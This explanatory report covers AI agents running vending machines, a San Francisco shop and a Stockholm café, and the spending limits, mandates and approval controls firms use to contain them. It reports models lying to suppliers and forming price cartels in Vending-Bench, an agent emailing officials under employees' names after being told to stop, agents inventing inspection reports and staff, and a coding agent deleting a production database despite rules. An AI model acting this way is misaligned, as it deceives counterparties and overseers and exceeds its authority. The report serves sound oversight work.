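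In the best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it already had goods in storage. Net worth did not penalize this, because an agent that spends $400 of its $500 on drinks nobody wants still has a net worth of $500 until somebody writes down the stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest score. Like the managers in Ackoff's case, somebody relying on net worth could have missed a growing surplus of stock.

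### The present version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores agents only on their bank balance after a simulated year. The starting balance and daily fee are the same, but suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. The scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because the run length and scoring have changed, but the best models now get through the year without their performance declining.

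*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. Andon Labs designed the test, and no person has a recorded score that high. Epoch AI takes its scores from Andon Labs' own table, so its page does not independently confirm them.

A newer model does not always earn more. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relayed Andon Labs' finding in November that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was taking a test. It recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

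### Lying and fixing prices

Claudius lost money by being too generous, whereas some models in Vending-Bench 2 made money by deceiving the people they dealt with. Each model in that benchmark receives instructions that only its balance at the end of the year counts. In one variant, the Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can write to one another.

According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement in the Arena that raised bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of twelve runs of the company's other business simulations.

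The most detailed examples come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price.

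| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
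| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Honest models sometimes seem to earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception found in earlier Claude models, though it still took part in some cartels, and that it earned much less than they had. But Astra earned the most without lying, so deception is not necessary to do well at the task. The models are few and differ in many other ways, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much deception adds to profit.

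Ordinary accounting checks would not catch most of this conduct. When a supplier lowers its price because of a false quote, the order, delivery and invoice still match. A stock count might reveal a duplicate delivery that the agent had hidden, but someone would have to compare the emails with earlier invoices to find the false quote. The firm also has less reason to look, because suppliers and customers bear the cost, as subpostmasters did at the Post Office.

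TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in a simulation, but cautions that this does not prove the model would do the same in a live business. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might lie more freely than it would to a real supplier, or it might behave better because it thinks someone is watching. Fable 5.2 shows that this suspicion can affect how a model trades, but not whether it would make the model more or less honest.

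### Simulated years and real customers

The main advantage of a simulation is that Andon Labs can repeat it. Five runs of Sonnet showed that the same model could build a good business or write to the FBI, whereas the result of one month in Anthropic's office could have been due to luck. The simulation also puts different models in the same situation, so Andon Labs can compare their earnings, which nobody can do for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 in the real shop. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in model fees, so a firm could afford to look for rare failures before trusting an agent with its stock.

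*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Sonnet's worst run in 2025 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's worst run both ended with exactly $476, and one would have to read the logs to tell whether they had failed for the same reason.

The real shop exposed problems that the designers of the drink-sales simulation had not thought to include, such as a craze for tungsten and an illegal contract for onions. Andon Labs used what it learned from its real machines to add dishonest suppliers and refund demands to the second version of the simulation. It has since put agents in charge of a shop and a café.

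Andon Labs' early results with real money are much less impressive than its simulated ones. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and try to run them at a profit. Eight of these businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, and inventing one is harder than restocking a vending machine, so this doesn't directly test the same skill. But a model's simulated profit is weak evidence that it could earn the same amount from real customers.

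## An AI-managed shop and café, 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a coffee bar in Stockholm, Andon Café, and put an AI agent in charge of each. The company had started with vending machines like the one in Anthropic's office, but said in its launch announcement, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, that these were "too easy" for the best models. The new agents could hire staff and sign contracts, so their mistakes could have longer-lasting effects than a bad stock order for a vending machine.

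Neither business was making a profit as of the latest reports, from September for the shop and November for the café. Andon Labs still listed both on its website in early December 2026, which suggests it had not given up on them.

### Who ran the shop

Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, says that the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and the goal of making a profit.

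Claudius had needed a person to pay for its stock, but Luna could spend money itself. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired two clerks. According to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's summary of a Bloomberg article, Luna also found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and posted a review.

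When people online asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from those of humans, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, described how Luna works instead. It claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers broken tools and doubts about strategy to "the Board". Andon Labs may well have meant the shop to work this way, but the post is another output of the agent and cannot replace the logs.

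People do the physical work and keep some of the authority. Andon Labs obtained the permits, legally employs the clerks and sorts out their pay when Luna cancels a shift. The clerks stack the shelves and deal with customers, but customers have to pay through Luna. The shop has no price labels, so customers ask for prices by telephone. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGATE reporter who tried to buy a can of Olipop soda. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

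One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and Luna, the AI manager, had a checklist. When Luna asked him to look for something in the back room, he sometimes ignored the request because he did not want to leave the sales floor. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off. Luna had authority over the money, but its authority on the shop floor depended on whether the clerks thought its instructions made sense.

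### Candles, rent and the missing profit

Luna kept ordering candles, which one worker said came in every possible size, scent and shape. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff lavatory and then put them on sale in the shop. It also scheduled too few people for the busy weekend period until Andon Labs discussed the problem with it. Later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days.

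Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An early count put the loss at about $13,000, and by mid-September the balance shown on the shop's screens had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000.

Ordinary running costs, rather than bad decisions, could explain the missing $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the two clerks worked a combined 60 hours a week at $23 an hour, the middle of the reported pay range, their wages over the same period would add about $30,000. That makes $67,500 before the cost of stock such as candles. For the balance to have fallen by only $40,000, the shop would have needed at least $27,500 in sales, or about $175 a day. The SFGATE reporter wrote that sales lagged far behind the cost of running the model, so Andon Labs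 probably pays some of these bills from another account. In that case, the shop has lost more than $40,000, and the balance on the screen doesn't measure its profit.

Luna's estimate that the shop breaks even at about $500 a day has a similar problem. Rent is roughly $250 a day and wages, on the same assumption, about $200. The estimate is reasonable if $500 means profit on the goods sold. If it means sales, and the goods cost half of what customers pay, the shop would keep only $250, which covers the rent but not the wages, and it would need to sell about $900 a day to break even.

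The odd orders were probably cheap. Even a hypothetical $3,000 of unsold candles would cost less than two weeks' rent. Luna's overall choice of stock was probably a more expensive mistake. The SFGATE reporter, visiting on a sunny weekday afternoon, found nobody else in the shop and compared the goods to joke Christmas presents. But the founders chose the street and the rent, and nobody knows whether a good human shopkeeper could have covered $7,500 a month there.

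### An agent as a manager of people

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) explains that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It warned the worker and arranged extra training, but took no action under the worker's contract.

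Eventually Andon Labs stepped in. It asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so strictly speaking Andon Labs had not delegated the decision. The company's request also encouraged that recommendation, since few managers would reread a lateness policy, look at 17 late arrivals and conclude that the worker was still a good fit.

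Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, and he rejected the idea that the case showed AI managers to be harsher. He seems right, as far as one case can show. But the leniency was accidental, and a clerk who gets repeated warnings under a policy the manager has forgotten can't tell which rules still apply. The shop suffered as well, because the worker had reportedly abandoned the counter during shifts and charged snacks to the shop's card. Given how often this worker was late, a spreadsheet that flagged anyone's third late arrival would have done so after about four shifts.

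Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. One applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, and only then learned that Luna was an AI. In Stockholm, the café's agent often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is considered impolite for an employer in Sweden.

Andon Labs limits the harm by guaranteeing the workers' pay. The company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now" (Fortune, 2026). The guarantee is a sensible precaution, but it means the experiment reveals little about how an agent would treat people whose wages it controlled.

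### Andon Café

The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its agent, Mona, originally ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of a little over $21,000. Andon Labs signed the lease and told Mona to run the place profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

Mona handled the paperwork well. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. This work might easily take a new owner weeks.

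Mona's stock orders were much worse. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

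Futurism reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days. On others it missed the bakery's deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Missing the deadline probably costs more than over-ordering, because a customer who came for lunch may leave without buying a coffee either.

By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left. If the sales revenue went into the same account as the budget, the café had spent at least $21,700 in a few weeks. AP reports that much of this went on one-time set-up costs, which any new café has. Nobody has published a breakdown separating those costs from purchases such as the gloves. As with the shop, the purchases that made the news were probably a small part of total spending.

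### Promises that a stock count would miss

Some of the agents' decisions committed the business for much longer than a bad napkin order, which is a one-time expense.

Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract. A long contract may be good value for an established café, but AP reported in May that it was unclear how long this experiment would last. Suppose the electricity costs $200 a month. A check on the size of each payment would allow $200, even though the contract would total $7,200 over 36 months, about a third of Mona's budget. To catch this, someone would have to count the contract's full value on the day the agent signs it.

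Luna applied for a loan, according to bzh.life. Borrowing is a different kind of risk from overspending, because the founders had capped their loss at $100,000 by giving Luna no more than that, and a lender's money would raise the cap without their having decided to. (The largest commitment in either business was still a human one. The shop's lease comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget.)

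Some commitments look like gains at first. Dr. Web's *Sechstausend Servietten und kein Toaster* credits Mona with selling 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, for 9,000 Swedish kronor. Mona also persuaded a startup to pay 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months. Both deals were enterprising and better than anything Claudius managed in its first month. But when the 9,000 kronor arrived, the café owed 300 coffees at 30 kronor each, which an accountant would record as a debt until they were served. A large screen in the café displays its revenue and balance in real time, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, but the balance alone would show the sale as pure gain.

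According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. This is more serious than the eggs because an official would reasonably hold the named employee to whatever the email promised, and the employee might not know the email existed. (The café's reported sales do not show the boom in the article's title.)

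### From too many orders to none

Andon Labs later moved Mona from Gemini to a newer model from OpenAI. In November the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the fee for running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings on many days, and that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. At ten customers a day and one napkin each, the 6,000 napkins would last about 600 days.

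The surplus of food had turned into a shortage. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese article that appears to describe the same visit, reports that Mona had stopped ordering any pastries or fresh food. It did this to eliminate waste, having detected in the summer that some pastries went unsold and were thrown away. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, and that some vowed never to come back.

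A profitable café normally throws away some food, because it must decide how much to stock before knowing how much customers will want. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who faces the same decision with the day's newspapers. In this invented example, a pastry costs the café $1 and sells for $3, and customers are equally likely to want two, four, six or eight pastries on any day.

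| Pastries ordered | Average sold | Average thrown away | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | $4.00 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | $6.50 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | $7.50 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | $7.00 |

The best order is six pastries a day, although a quarter of them are thrown away. An extra pastry is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above its cost divided by its price, which is one in three here. A manager who wanted to waste nothing could still order two a day and make $4. Ordering none is the worst choice in the table, and it also turns away the most people who might have bought coffee with their pastry.

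The mistake is hard to see in the sales figures. A café that stocks no pastries sells none, so after a few months its records seem to show that nobody wants them. Phantom stock makes an empty shelf hard to detect in much the same way. The baristas could see customers leaving. Customers could phone the café to complain to Mona, but according to Kenh14, callers only heard the opening hours repeated.

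The dates don't really support the conclusion that Gemini ordered too much and its replacement too little. The barista said that the fresh food stopped in the summer, while Kenh14 describes the new model as an upgrade to help the café through the winter. The new model may therefore have inherited the ban, and it did not bring the pastries back even though it was the better model. Kenh14 also dates Mona's takeover to June, two months late, which is a reason not to rely on its chronology.

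### Forgetting, misjudging and believing

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames many of the café's repeated orders on the model's limited context window. She told AP, as quoted by PC Gamer, that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" having placed it. Dr. Web writes that Mona had already ordered napkins three times when it ordered them again. If each order were for 1,500 napkins (an invented figure), each would look fairly reasonable on its own, but the four would total 6,000.

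A plain reordering program doesn't have this fault, because it keeps its count of stock on order in a database, where the count stays on record. An agent could use the same database, if it reliably looked there first. The forgotten attendance policy has the same cause, and the same fix would have helped. Each time a new photograph arrived, Luna mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Luna seems to have misread the photographs and, because of its poor memory, kept repeating the mistake.

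Dr. Web attributes the egg order to forgetting as well, but an agent with a perfect record of its orders would still have bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona either lacked or did not use the information that there was no stove, which any barista would have noticed on the first morning. The tinned tomatoes were a similar mistake. They were a logical way to avoid spoilage, but they were useless in a fresh sandwich.

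Mona's ban on pastries was bad commercial judgment, and more memory might have made it worse, since Mona would have remembered every pastry that went stale. The cause of Luna's candle purchases is less clear. Repeated orders for the same candle would suggest that Luna had forgotten the last delivery, but it bought many different kinds. This suggests that it overestimated demand for candles, though it may have forgotten how many it already had.

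Claudius had lost much of its money by believing customers or giving in to them. That weakness is less visible here. The reported ordering mistakes began with the agents, not with a stranger's message, and Mona's dealings with outsiders brought in 12,000 kronor. But the newer agents may still be easy to fool. Both take calls from anyone, and Mona arranged a video call with another AI agent that wanted to learn from its experience. That did no reported harm, but the same openness could lead an agent to pay a false invoice or change a supplier's bank details in response to an email. Friendly customers don't test for this kind of weakness, which the newsroom reporters had exposed in Claudius.

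### Research or publicity

Hanna Petersson says Andon Labs runs the businesses because AI will be a big part of the job market and the company wants to see which ethical questions arise before that happens. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, Lukas Petersson adds that the company chose Sweden partly to see how an agent would cope with "European bureaucracy". The founders never expected quick profits from the shop. They told KTVU that models would improve greatly over the three-year lease and that they would install better ones as they appeared.

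Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as "a marketing tool", and admitted that his own article was helping to promote it. The SFGATE reporter objected that people still had to approve Luna's decisions and that the experiment was not set up to produce proper results. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

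Barmann has a point about marketing. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes Andon Labs' main business as safety tests that AI developers commission before they release a model, and publicity must help sell them. In September the company also announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents. But an experiment can be good publicity and still be informative, and a company that only wanted to advertise its agents would be unlikely to publicize the exploding eggs.

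Newspapers report Luna's mistakes but little of its routine work, because an order for 6,000 napkins makes a better story than a correct order for milk. If Luna made just two dozen decisions a day, it would have made about 3,700 between April and mid-September, and twenty bad ones would be an error rate of about half a per cent. Nobody outside the company can work out the real rate, or how much harm the errors did, without a full log.

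The two businesses show that an agent can get a shop open, with permits, staff and stock, and then fail at tasks that cheap inventory programs have handled for decades. They can't show whether an agent is a worse manager than a person, because Andon Labs did not give a person the same premises and money. PC Gamer's writer, who once managed a bar, offers only an anecdotal comparison, remembering twenty bottles of grenadine as the worst order of that career.

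The shop's novelty also makes its sales figures hard to use. Some people came in only because an AI ran it, while others may have stayed away because they did not want to buy a soda by telephone. The results may not reflect the best that agents could do in 2026, because in August, four months after the opening, Luna was still running on its original model.

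## Controls inside the firm: limits, checks, stopping and fallback

Andon Labs limited its risk at the San Francisco shop by giving the agent Luna only $100,000. This crude control works even if nobody understands the agent, because it can't spend more once its payment card is empty. But an agent can spend the whole sum before anyone checks, and it can make promises without using the card. A firm can set tighter controls if it first works out how much a system could lose before a person stopped it.

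### How much a system can lose

Suppose a shop gives an AI agent a card with a limit of $500 an order and no daily cap. The agent places 40 orders a day, so it can spend $20,000 a day without breaking the limit. If the bookkeeper compares the card statement with the deliveries once a week, the agent can spend $140,000 before she sees a problem. A daily cap of $2,000 reduces that to $14,000.

| Daily cap | Reconciliation | Most the agent can spend unnoticed |
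|---|---|---|
| None | Weekly | $140,000 |
| None | Daily | $20,000 |
| $2,000 | Weekly | $14,000 |
| $2,000 | Daily | $2,000 |

At the agent's usual 40 orders a day, daily reconciliation without a cap limits losses almost as well as a cap with weekly reconciliation, but it doesn't keep the agent to that rate. A fault that made it place 400 orders could cost $200,000 by the evening, whereas the cap would still stop it at $2,000.

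If the bookkeeper takes a day to find someone who can cancel the card, the agent can spend another $2,000. Cancelling the card also doesn't release the shop from contracts the agent has already made. If the agent has accepted a three-year lease on a coffee machine by email, at $450 a month, each payment is below $500, so neither limit blocks it. The payments match a real machine, so reconciling the accounts won't reveal a problem. The shop owes $16,200 over the lease, which is more than the agent could spend on the card in a week.

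This gives a rough rule:

**possible loss ≈ spending rate × (time to notice + time to stop) + commitments that nobody can undo**

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, and almost all of its loss built up while the system was still running. When Zillow paused new offers, it still had contracts for 8,200 homes, which the pause did not cancel.

The result is a maximum, and the actual loss will usually be smaller because surplus goods have some value and a supplier may take them back. But the spending rate has to include everything the agent can give away. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a vending agent that offered $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour". A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with the credit he was buying. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, though the agent later cancelled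 orders from the promotion. A limit on purchases would not have applied to this sale.

### Setting limits

An order limit stops a single large mistake and a daily cap limits the damage from many small ones in a day, but only an exposure limit caps the total loss however long the mistakes continue. Firms have long limited exposure in petty cash by giving a clerk a fixed float and topping it up only in exchange for receipts.

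The shop could give its agent a $5,000 float and have the bookkeeper top it up after she has matched purchases to deliveries. If she goes on holiday for two weeks and nobody replaces her, the agent can spend no more than $5,000, whereas with only the daily cap it could spend $28,000. However, the shop may run out of milk if the agent uses up the float before she returns.

A spending limit has to be higher than what the firm spends on its busiest normal day, or staff will keep raising it. If a shop usually spends $900 a day and has never needed more than $1,700, a daily cap of $2,000 is reasonable. The shop may need a cap of $3,000 before Christmas, and that increase should expire automatically in January.

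An agent may also split a purchase to get around the limit on a single order. If the card refuses an order for $900, two orders for $450 will go through, and a model that treats the refusal as a problem to solve may well try that. The daily cap counts both orders toward the same total. The bank or the ordering software, rather than the agent's instructions, has to enforce the single-order limit and the daily cap.

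### Checking the data before an order goes out

The simplest data checks reject impossible values, such as a reorder point above the maximum stock, but miss plausible errors, as Target Canada's checks did.

Comparing an order with recent sales catches more errors. The hardware shop sells 210 tins of paint a week, so 500 tins would last about two and a half weeks, and 3,000 would last more than 14. A program could hold any order that exceeds eight weeks' sales. This check would have caught a manager accidentally adding a zero, but not the confusion between tins and boxes of six, because the program counted the 500 boxes it ordered as 500 tins.

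The price would have revealed the confusion. If a tin costs $5, the program calculates a total of $2,500, but the supplier confirms an order for $15,000. Holding every order whose confirmed total differs from the calculated one by more than 10% is a good check because the supplier works out its total from its own records. The check fails if the shop's record has both the wrong pack size and the price per box, because the two totals then match.

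A new product has no sales history or past price, so a person should review the first order. Someone should also open the first box and count its contents before the software is allowed to reorder. Target Canada had 75,000 products, and checking them this way at five minutes each would have taken 6,250 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Their wages would have been small compared with the more than $1 billion the business lost before tax in 2013. However, the counting could not have started until goods arrived.

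### Separate access and independent records

A firm separates people's duties by giving them different jobs, but with software it has to separate access too, because an agent that can read a file of passwords can do whatever those passwords allow. The ordering agent should therefore have no access that would let it add a supplier to the payment list, change a supplier's bank details, mark goods as received or edit a stock count.

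A small shop can manage this with few people. The agent places orders, and the bank pays only suppliers on a list that the owner controls. A clerk checks deliveries without seeing the order, and so has to count the boxes instead of ticking off the expected quantity. Counting takes longer, and the owner has to maintain the list herself. A second AI agent is a cheaper checker, but a much weaker one if it runs on the same model as the first, as Seymour Cash and Claudius did.

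Reconciliation needs a source that the system cannot write to. A supplier's statement is especially useful because it lists goods the firm has not yet paid for.

An agent's description of a firm's controls is not evidence that those controls exist. When Andon Labs asked one agent for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist, the agent supplied a link and a summary with invented findings and the date of the next inspection. An agent running on the same model was asked who kept prices fair. It described a pricing team and claimed that at least two roles reviewed every price change, then invented four people when asked for their names. An auditor who accepted that answer would have recorded a separation of duties that did not exist.

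### Signed payment mandates

An ordinary card limit checks the amount of a payment but not whether the owner wanted the goods. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a buyer attach signed instructions, called mandates, to an agent's purchases. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

Suppose a café owner wants her agent to buy a coffee grinder when the price drops. She lets it buy either of two models, from either of two shops, for no more than $300, before the end of the month. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires her to approve these conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. Software then signs the conditions with a cryptographic key, so any later change is detectable.

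When the agent finds a grinder for $280, the shop signs a description of the basket. The agent then signs an approval that includes a hash of that description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the basket. The shop checks the grinder against the owner's conditions, and the payment companies check the amount and the payee. If any condition fails, or the checking software doesn't recognise a condition, the purchase does not go through. A shop that is unsure can ask the owner to approve the purchase.

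AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it regards preventing prompt injection as infeasible. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions to the agent in a web page or message. The mandate is supposed to limit the damage when that happens, and can set a total budget, a maximum number of payments and how often the agent may pay.

A budget limits spending only if someone keeps a running total. The documentation requires the checker to add each approved payment to the earlier ones, so two companies that checked payments separately could each approve the full budget. The units are also unclear. The maximum for one payment is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but the documentation's example is 100.50. The total budget has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If a firm enters $1,000 as 100000 cents and the checker treats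 the number as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000. Target Canada's assistants made the same kind of mistake with inches and centimetres.

A valid set of mandates is good evidence that someone with the right key approved certain conditions, that the shop offered a particular basket and that the purchase met those conditions. Mandates would have helped in one of Andon Labs' cases, where customers copied an employee's Slack profile but could not have copied the employee's key.

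A signed mandate doesn't prove that the purchase was sensible, that the goods arrived or that the person with the key had authority to spend the firm's money. Mona could have bought 6,000 napkins under a mandate that allowed napkins. The current version of the mandate system also cannot split one shopping list across several baskets, because its designers would first have to prevent duplicate orders, a problem Mona also had. The system would not catch the coffee-machine lease if the agent agreed to it by email. Mandates supply evidence about a bad purchase, but the card networks have to decide who bears the loss.

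A shop can't yet count on its suppliers to accept mandates. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, in April 2026, and that the version allowing purchases without a person present still has a pre-release number. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop AP2 further, along with Verifiable Intent, a related framework for recording what a user authorised. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* says that framework is relevant to business purchasing as well as to consumers.

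EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do, information they do not routinely share today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Approval for decisions that are hard to undo

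People can't review every order carefully for long, so the firm should save their attention for commitments it can't easily reverse. Reviewing 40 orders a day at three minutes each would take two hours, while reviewing two unusual ones would take six minutes. The agent can reorder milk by itself, but a person should approve any loan, contract longer than a month, promise of future goods or deletion of records.

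The customers who copied an employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because Andon Labs still had a person complete every purchase. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer pretending to have $1 million. Both mistakes were absurd enough for almost anyone to spot, so they are little help in estimating how many plausible ones a reviewer would miss.

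Approval also causes delays. Andon Labs staff handled refunds manually, and once took at least half an hour to respond when customers asked for them. The supervising agent filled its notes with warnings of a "nuclear payment apocalypse". An agent should have other work to do while it waits, and unanswered requests should expire and be treated as refused.

### An agent deletes a company's records

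PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the AI programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's live data. The agent was working on a routine task in a test version of the system when a login failed. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token, a password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

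Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent ignored written instructions against destructive actions. The rule that Crane quotes is about commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so it did not literally cover the database, though any sensible employee would have understood its purpose. Still, a written rule has to describe the mistake in advance, while a token without permission to delete would have blocked the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning.

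The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, but its account is weak evidence of the cause. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

PocketOS had three kinds of backup, and they did very different things:

- The most recent copies were in the same storage volume as the live data, and the same request deleted them or at least made them unavailable.
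- A three-month-old copy survived. PocketOS restored it, which got its customers working again but left out every booking since.
- Railway kept separate copies at another site in case of disaster. More than 30 hours after the deletion, it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from calendars, emails and payment records at Stripe, a payment company. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were still paying it through Stripe but no longer had an account in the restored database. Stripe's records were useful because the agent had no access to them.

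Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, which is closer to Crane's first account than to the final outcome.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Each company had reasons to blame the other. PocketOS could also have recovered without waiting for an answer if it had kept a recent copy of its own outside Railway.

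Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, so customers could undo them if somebody noticed in time. But the agent sent its request through an older route that had no delay. Railway has since added the delay there too. A bank could use the same safeguard by holding the first payment to a new supplier overnight. Firms have to apply the delay to every route, because an agent may try one that people rarely use.

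A backup also needs a different password from the live data, and someone has to practise restoring it. If a firm takes 50 bookings a day, a copy made last night misses up to 50, while one made 90 days ago misses 4,500.

### Alerts and automatic stops

An alert helps a firm notice a problem sooner only if a particular person has to answer it. Each alert needs an owner, a deputy to cover holidays and a deadline for responding, and the owner needs permission to stop the system without asking anyone. If neither person responds by the deadline, the system should automatically stop placing orders.

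False alarms are the main drawback of checks. Suppose a firm sends 400 orders a day, 250 days a year, and a check wrongly flags 1% of them, or 1,000 a year. If the firm has five serious mistakes a year, the owner will see 200 false alarms for every serious mistake and will probably start dismissing alarms. A looser check that wrongly flags 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms a year, but it might miss one or two of the five mistakes. The firm can use the stricter check for expensive orders and the looser one for the rest.

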